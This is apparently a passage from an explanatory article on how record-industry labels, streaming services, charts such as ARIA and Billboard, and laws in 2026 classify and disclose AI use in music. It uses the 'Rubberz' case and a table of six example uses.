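The song appears to have peaked at number 58, the figure Defector still gave in a column written after Fenix had stopped denying the AI use. It reached that position despite two months of accusations, which may have kept it from climbing higher or helped it spread. There is no sign that his label dropped him or that Billboard removed the song, whose run began before the chart rules adopted that summer. It is also unclear whether the admission reduced his audience, since a two-month-old single may be fading anyway.

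Some people had liked the song all along, even though they didn't believe the denials. The musician will.i.am, who promotes AI, called it "dope" and said it was obviously made with AI. Many commenters on Medasin's first video said they didn't care. Gee had reported in June that Fenix planned an album of similar songs.

Defector's columnist thinks the sound has already spread to other rappers, and hears "Hollywood", a track on Future's album *The Real Me*, as a non-AI imitation of "Rubberz". This is one critic's impression, and eighties nostalgia was popular before either song. If the columnist is right, an AI generator has influenced a record that contains none of its output, so AI detectors would not reveal the influence.

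## Rules for labelling AI music and for the charts

When "Rubberz" came out in June 2026, Fenix Flexin's label had no clear duty to tell anyone that it was made partly with AI. Apple Music's disclosure tags were still optional, Spotify would not request disclosure for another two months, and Billboard had no ban on AI songs. By October, the record industry, several streaming services and the Australian charts had introduced new rules. Most of these rules rely on people declaring their own AI use, and most cover the recording but not the songwriting.

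### The record industry's two labels

On 10 July 2026 eight organisations proposed two labels, "AI-Generated" and "AI-Assisted", for streaming services to show beside a song. The eight included IFPI, which represents record companies worldwide, its American counterpart the RIAA, the Grammys, and SAG-AFTRA, a union whose members include recording artists.

Press reports disagree about whether an AI lead vocal is enough to make a song "AI-Generated", but under the official definition it is. IFPI's *Music Community Introduces New Labeling Program to Distinguish Generative AI* (2026) reserves the label for recordings in which generative AI produced "the entirety or the primary portion of the creative elements". Its three examples, joined by "or", are an AI-generated lead vocal, an AI-generated key instrumental performance, and music generated entirely from a prompt. A song with a human band and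 an AI singer therefore gets the same label as one generated entirely from a prompt. The announcement probably added to the confusion, because its introduction contrasts "wholly AI recordings" with those in which human artists used AI in limited ways, and a song with a human band and an AI singer fits neither description.

"AI-Assisted" is for recordings that humans substantially created, with generative AI supplying "some expressive elements". Humans must have performed the lead vocal and the primary instruments. If Treblo generated the synthesizers, which are the primary instruments in "Rubberz", the record is "AI-Generated" even if Fenix Flexin sang the lead vocal himself.

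The scheme is voluntary. The announcement does not specify who must declare AI use or who would check, and it sets no penalty for a false label. The scheme excludes lyrics, composition, music videos and cover art "at this point". Suno said it supported transparency but wanted artists, rights holders, distributors and streaming services to decide together how to show it. The streaming services' trade body, DIMA, replied that it had long wanted accurate data from the people who deliver the music. No major service had announced plans to adopt the labels by 13 July, according to Hypebot's *New AI Labeling Standard for Music Draws Support — and Hesitation* (2026).

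The organisations promised the labels for "the near future". Apple and Spotify have since announced their own schemes, which don't use the two categories.

### What the streaming services require

Apple Music introduced its Transparency Tags in March for artwork, tracks, compositions and music videos. The track tag applies when AI has generated a material portion of a sound recording, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Apple Music launches AI transparency tags*. The composition tag also covers lyrics. MacRumors' *Apple Music Rolling Out Disclosure Tags for AI-Made Songs* (2026) reported that record labels and distributors could decide for themselves what counted as AI-generated, and that Apple assumed an untagged song contained no AI.

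On 20 August Apple told those companies by email that the tags would become compulsory wherever AI had created "a material portion of the content". Listeners would see a "Made With AI" label later in the year. The Next Web's *Apple Music will label AI songs* notes that Apple announced no penalty for leaving off a tag and no threshold for "material". Apple did define one category, "AI-platform-generated" content, as anything "primarily derived from a generative AI service". Complete Music Update's *Apple Music to start labelling tracks ‘Made With AI’* (2026) says that wording is very much open to interpretation. The labels don't seem to have appeared by early December.

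Apple could check the declarations. Oliver Schusser, who runs Apple Music, said in April the company had built software that shows which AI model made a track. Apple hasn't said whether it will compare the results with the tags. Schusser also said every record label in the world was delivering AI music and that "they might not know about it". A label may therefore leave out a tag by mistake because the producer didn't tell it about the AI.

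Spotify's scheme labels artists. On 11 August the company asked them to say whether they were human or AI (Carman, 2026, *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they’re humans or AI*). According to The Next Web, Spotify planned to put badges on the profiles of AI artists from mid-September and keep them out of its recommendations, and artists can appeal. Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026) adds that listeners will eventually be able to report profiles they suspect. The scheme would suit a case like the Velvet Sundown, but Fenix Flexin could truthfully have answered "human" and released "Rubberz" without a badge.

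YouTube Music added labels for AI-generated content on 14 October. In *YouTube Music adds new labels for AI-generated content*, Bonk (2026) asked for a way to hide all of it, which presumably didn't exist yet. Some smaller services have gone further. In June Tidal said it would stop paying royalties on AI-generated music, and Bandcamp and Qobuz refuse wholly AI songs. Beatport, which sells music to DJs, announced a similar ban in August and said it would tag AI-assisted tracks. The heaviest penalties are for wholly AI songs, which professional songwriters have the least reason to make.

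### The chart principles

A chart can refuse to count a song, which gives chart rules more force than a label. On 29 July the three major record companies and a group of independents proposed principles for AI recordings, as Complete Music Update's *Record labels come together to propose rules* (2026) reported. The next day IFPI (2026) applied them to the charts it runs itself. Compilers must leave out a recording developed with generative AI if there is "reason to believe" that it fails any of six conditions:

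- every AI service used to develop the recording is authorised and lawful
- the recording is "substantially human made"
- it raises no concerns about manipulated streams or chart positions
- it complies with the law, including copyright and personality rights
- its release doesn't breach the AI service's own terms
- streaming services tell listeners about the AI use, as any applicable law or industry labelling standard requires.

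The last condition gives the voluntary July labels some force, since a song that should be labelled but isn't could lose its chart place. The condition about terms could rule out a song that uses a beat made on Suno's free plan, which hasn't included commercial rights.

The authorised-service condition is the most contentious. A song with AI backing vocals can chart if they came from a licensed program, but could be disqualified if they came from an unlicensed one. Suno has licences from Warner and BMG for its v6 models, but Universal and Sony are still suing it over their recordings, so it isn't obvious how a chart compiler should classify it. Universal and Sony also helped to propose the rule. They can fairly say that a chart shouldn't reward the use of unlicensed tools, but they would gain leverage over Suno if its customers' songs couldn't chart.

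IFPI's principles don't include a declaration form or a method of checking, so each chart has to supply its own. IFPI applied the principles directly in 28 countries across Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia, and named 24 more where it was working with national chart organisations. Neither list includes the United States or Britain.

### Australia's version

The Australian Recording Industry Association (ARIA) has published the most detailed rules, which took effect with the chart dated 31 August 2026. Anyone who submits a release for the charts must now answer a question about generative AI. In its FAQ, ARIA (2026) divides recordings into three groups.

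Under ARIA's rules, an AI-generated recording can't chart. ARIA uses the same definition as the July announcement, so an AI lead vocal or key instrumental part is enough to make a recording AI-generated. Human mixing or editing afterwards doesn't change that. AI-assisted recordings can chart, including those with AI backing vocals or a human vocal that software has translated into another language. The remaining group covers uses too minor to affect eligibility, including AI mastering, stem separation, AI drum machines and short AI samples in the background.

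ARIA relies on the declaration and doesn't routinely test recordings. If someone raises a credible concern, it asks the rights holder for more information and gives them a chance to submit evidence. A disputed case can go to ARIA's chart committee and then its board, which includes representatives of independent labels and artists.

ARIA's code of practice (2026) allows it to remove an ineligible song from past and future charts, withdraw its gold or platinum status, and ask for any chart award back. Suppliers must act honestly and take reasonable care that their information is accurate. Refusing to help ARIA check a song's eligibility can itself lead to removal. ARIA won't publish a list of the songs it has assessed or excluded, so the public may never learn why it removed one.

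A producer whose song fails under the rule can replace the AI parts with human performances and submit the new version, which starts without the old one's chart history. If labels do this often, session musicians could regain a little work.

ARIA has not adopted IFPI's condition about authorised AI services for its charts, because it thinks licensing is still developing too quickly. PBS's *Australia’s music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* reported that eligible music must come from legal AI services, but according to ARIA's own answers, the charts have no such rule. The condition does apply to the ARIA Awards. Music Business Worldwide's *ARIA blocks AI-generated recordings from Australia’s official charts* explains that the awards criteria also bar recordings in which AI is "the sole or central element".

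### Billboard and the Grammys

Billboard has not followed ARIA in excluding some AI recordings from its charts. RouteNote's *Can AI-Generated Music Enter the Charts?* (2026) describes a new system from Luminate, which supplies Billboard's chart data, that flags AI recordings but does not ban them. Billboard also uses Deezer's detector to identify AI tracks on its charts, according to Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026), a guest article by Steve Canfield of the songwriting company Song Cage. A song like "Rubberz" could apparently still reach the Hot 100, although ARIA would exclude it if AI generated the main instrumental part.

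In 2023, the Recording Academy changed the Grammy rules so that only human creators can win and a work with no human authorship can't enter any category. A work that uses some AI can enter if the human contribution is more than trivial and is relevant to the category. Songwriting awards require meaningful human authorship in the music or lyrics, and performance awards require it in the performance. A song by human writers with an AI singer could therefore win for its writing but not for its vocal.

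This avoids some of the problems of giving a single verdict on a whole record. It also makes the Grammys one of the few bodies with a rule about AI in songwriting, but judges who hear a finished song can't tell who wrote each part any better than other listeners can.

### Laws on AI audio

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark the audio they produce so that software can recognise it as artificial. It also requires anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deep fake to disclose that it is artificial. The Act defines a deep fake as content that resembles a real person, object, place or event and would falsely appear authentic. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, and lawmakers later gave generators already on the market until about the end of that year to add the marks. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up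 to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

The marking duty falls on Suno and its competitors, so it applies even when a customer hides their use of AI. But a mark is useful only if somebody looks for it, and the Act doesn't require record labels to scan the stems that producers deliver. A producer may also damage the mark by chopping up a generated horn line and mixing it under drums.

The duty to disclose deep fakes has little bearing on hidden professional use. An invented voice that resembles no real singer is probably not a deep fake. An imitation of Jelly Roll on a demo resembles a real person, but the few people who hear it, including Jelly Roll, are unlikely to think he sang it. For creative works, the Act also allows a disclosure that doesn't spoil the audience's enjoyment.

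A draft European code of practice on these disclosures uses labels similar to the record industry's but defines them differently. According to Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, "fully AI-generated" would apply only to deep fakes with no human-authored element. Xania Monet's songs have lyrics written by a human, so they couldn't be "fully AI-generated" under the draft code, but they would be "AI-Generated" under the July definition because AI sings them.

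California's AI Transparency Act places a similar marking duty on providers of large generators, and in 2025 the state's legislators moved its start date to 2 August 2026. Suno added watermarking and fingerprinting to its output in August 2026, according to The Next Web. The timing suggests that the laws influenced Suno's decision, though the lawsuits it faced may also have been a factor. China has required labels on AI-generated audio since September 2025.

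A code registered in February 2026 requires Australian commercial radio stations to disclose when they use synthetic voices on air (Lee, 2026, *ACMA updates commercial radio code with AI disclosure, kids-hours and music debate*). The rule seems aimed at AI presenters, and a station probably would not have to announce an AI singer on a record.

### Six cases

The table applies the July labels, Apple's tags and ARIA's chart rule to six uses of AI. It assumes that everyone declares honestly and that the songs raise no concerns about streaming fraud.

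| Use of AI | July label | Apple Music tag | ARIA chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human recording of a song with an AI demo | None | None, unless AI wrote a material part of the song | Eligible |
| AI-generated soul sample | "AI-Generated" if it is a key part, otherwise "AI-Assisted" | Track tag if material | Ineligible if it is a key part, otherwise eligible |
| One AI-corrected word in a vocal | "AI-Assisted" or none | Probably none | Eligible |
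| AI-written lyrics sung by a person | None | Composition tag | Probably eligible |
| Charli XCX's AI sampling plugin | Depends on what it generated | Track tag if it generated a material part | Eligible unless it generated a key part |
| Song generated from a prompt | "AI-Generated" | Track and composition tags | Ineligible |

Nearly all the labelling and chart rules fail to cover songs that were demoed with AI but recorded by humans. Lauren Christy and Maggie Reaves can pitch Suno demos, and nobody has to label the resulting records. One possible exception is IFPI's condition that the AI services used "to develop the recording" must be authorised. If a band copies a drum pattern from a Suno demo, someone could argue that Suno helped to develop the recording. That reading is strained, and a chart compiler could apply it only if they knew about the demo.

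ARIA's rule could hurt songs with AI-generated soul samples most. If a generated horn loop runs under the whole song, it looks very much like a "key instrumental performance", and the rapper's human vocal wouldn't keep the record on the Australian chart. A brief horn stab in the background wouldn't count. Much of the hip-hop that Young Guru describes falls between these, and labels will presumably argue that the drums are the key part. That argument is unusually attractive because ARIA treats AI drum machines as negligible, even though the drums can matter more than any other instrument in a rap track.

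The July definition sets no minimum for "some expressive elements", so a strict label manager could mark Teddy Swims's whole song "AI-Assisted" because of one corrected word, which would be less than 1% of a 300-word song. Most managers would probably treat the correction as ordinary vocal editing.

Organisations treat AI-written lyrics differently. The July labels don't cover lyrics, but Apple's composition tag does. The clause in ARIA's code refers only to "creative elements" and doesn't mention writing. At the Grammys, a song with a human-written melody might qualify for a songwriting award even if a chatbot wrote all the lyrics.

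The pop star Charli XCX's use of an AI sampling plugin is hard to classify because "AI sampling" can mean several things. The classification depends on what the plugin does, regardless of its name or whether its maker advertises it as AI. If it only separates or rearranges an existing recording, ARIA would probably ignore it, but she would still need to clear the sample. If it turns her own singing into an instrument, the track would be AI-assisted, since ARIA explicitly lists that use. If it generates a new loop and she builds the song on it, she is in the same position as the producer with the horn line.

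Only the song generated from a prompt gets a clear answer under all three schemes. Even that song might not carry Spotify's badge, because a real singer could release it under their own name.

### Rules for records and not for songs

Canfield's main objection is that the July labels and the chart principles leave out "the entire songwriting stage". He accepts the practical reason for this. A generated performance leaves traces in the sound, but no test can distinguish a verse written by an AI from one written by a person. He also points out that Apple had a composition tag four months before the industry chose a standard without one.

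The practical reason for treating songwriting differently from recording is weaker than it looks. The July scheme relies on declarations, and these can cover who wrote the chorus as easily as who played the guitar. Nobody intends to verify the declarations about recording, so unverifiable ones about writing are not obviously worse.

A better defence of the narrower rule is that listeners who object to AI music seem to object most to artificial performers, and they would learn very little from a label on every song whose writer asked a chatbot for a rhyme. But this defence doesn't justify ignoring a generated chorus melody, which may be the most memorable part of the record.

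A Swedish case shows how people can still cite human songwriting in a dispute about a recording. In January 2026, IFPI's Swedish branch barred a song by Jacub, an AI artist, from the national chart because it was mainly AI-generated. The team behind it replied that human songwriters and producers had made it through a deliberate creative process. That may well have been true of the words or the melody, but it didn't answer the complaint about the recording. Charts that require songs to be "substantially human made" without defining the term can expect the same defence.

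### Honest artists and the stigma

A singer who declares AI backing vocals gets a label that a rival can avoid by hiding them. There is some evidence that an AI label makes listeners less willing to replay or share a song, so the honest singer may lose money. Luminate found in July that 38% of Americans were less interested in music made with generative AI and 28% were more interested, according to Canfield. A label could therefore attract some listeners, but most pop singers would probably lose more than they gained from it.

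ARIA's rule gives the makers of an ineligible song an even stronger reason to lie. If they declare the AI vocal, they certainly lose the chart place. If they lie, they lose it only if someone finds out. Lying pays when

(1 − q) × V > q × P,

where V is the value of the chart place, q is the chance of exposure, and P is whatever exposure costs beyond losing the place. Suppose the place is worth $10,000 and the chance of exposure is 10%. The extra cost would have to exceed $90,000 before honesty was the better choice. ARIA can take back an award and withdraw a gold record, but most of its listed penalties only put the artist where an honest declaration would have left them. Embarrassment might supply the rest of the $90,000 for a major star. It probably wouldn't for an unknown.

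### Whether self-declaration can work

Enforcement looks weak almost everywhere. Apple has announced no penalty, the July labels carry none, and ARIA waits for a complaint. Detectors can help with wholly AI songs, but they are much less reliable when the AI part is small. A human musician could lose a chart place to a false positive, so ARIA is sensible to ask for evidence before it decides. Artists would have little trouble proving that a real person sang if they kept the session files, but they might struggle if they deleted everything.

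The rules could still change behaviour even if they catch few liars. A label that must answer ARIA's question or tag its songs for Apple has a reason to ask the producer in writing about AI use. A producer who hides AI-generated horns then has to lie to a client, which could have consequences under the contract. Many Sonarworks respondents said they would disclose AI use if asked. If they meant it, asking producers may matter more than checking their music.

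Asking whether a song used AI won't help when the person answering doesn't know. Kenny Chesney, for example, didn't know about the AI use in his demo. A rapper who buys a finished beat online may never speak to its maker. A declaration is reliable only if everyone who contributed to the song is candid about using AI.

### Whether "assisted" will cover everything

The July definition of "AI-Assisted" could come to cover most popular music. Seven in ten respondents to the Sonarworks survey used AI at least occasionally, and a cautious record company might apply the label to every record on which anyone had used an AI program. If 95 of the 100 songs on a chart carried the label, listeners would learn almost nothing from it, though its absence might become a selling point for the other five.

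The definition's wording is narrower than that. Removing hum from a guitar track doesn't generate an expressive element, and ARIA's list of negligible uses exempts much of what the survey respondents were doing. Record labels may not apply the definition so carefully, because they face no penalty for marking too much as AI but could face complaints for marking too little.

This objection also weakens the one about stigma. A label that nearly every hit carries can't do much harm to any one singer, so it would hurt honest artists less as it became more common and less informative. It would probably hurt them most at the beginning, when only a few songs carry it.

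More specific credits, such as "AI backing vocals" or "AI-generated horn sample", could appear beside the names of the drummer and the mixing engineer. A listener who objects to artificial singers but not artificial horns could then choose songs accordingly. IFPI and the RIAA say they expect to offer fans additional information as the labels become more common. But producers would have to disclose more, and someone would have to remember, months after the session, where each sound came from.
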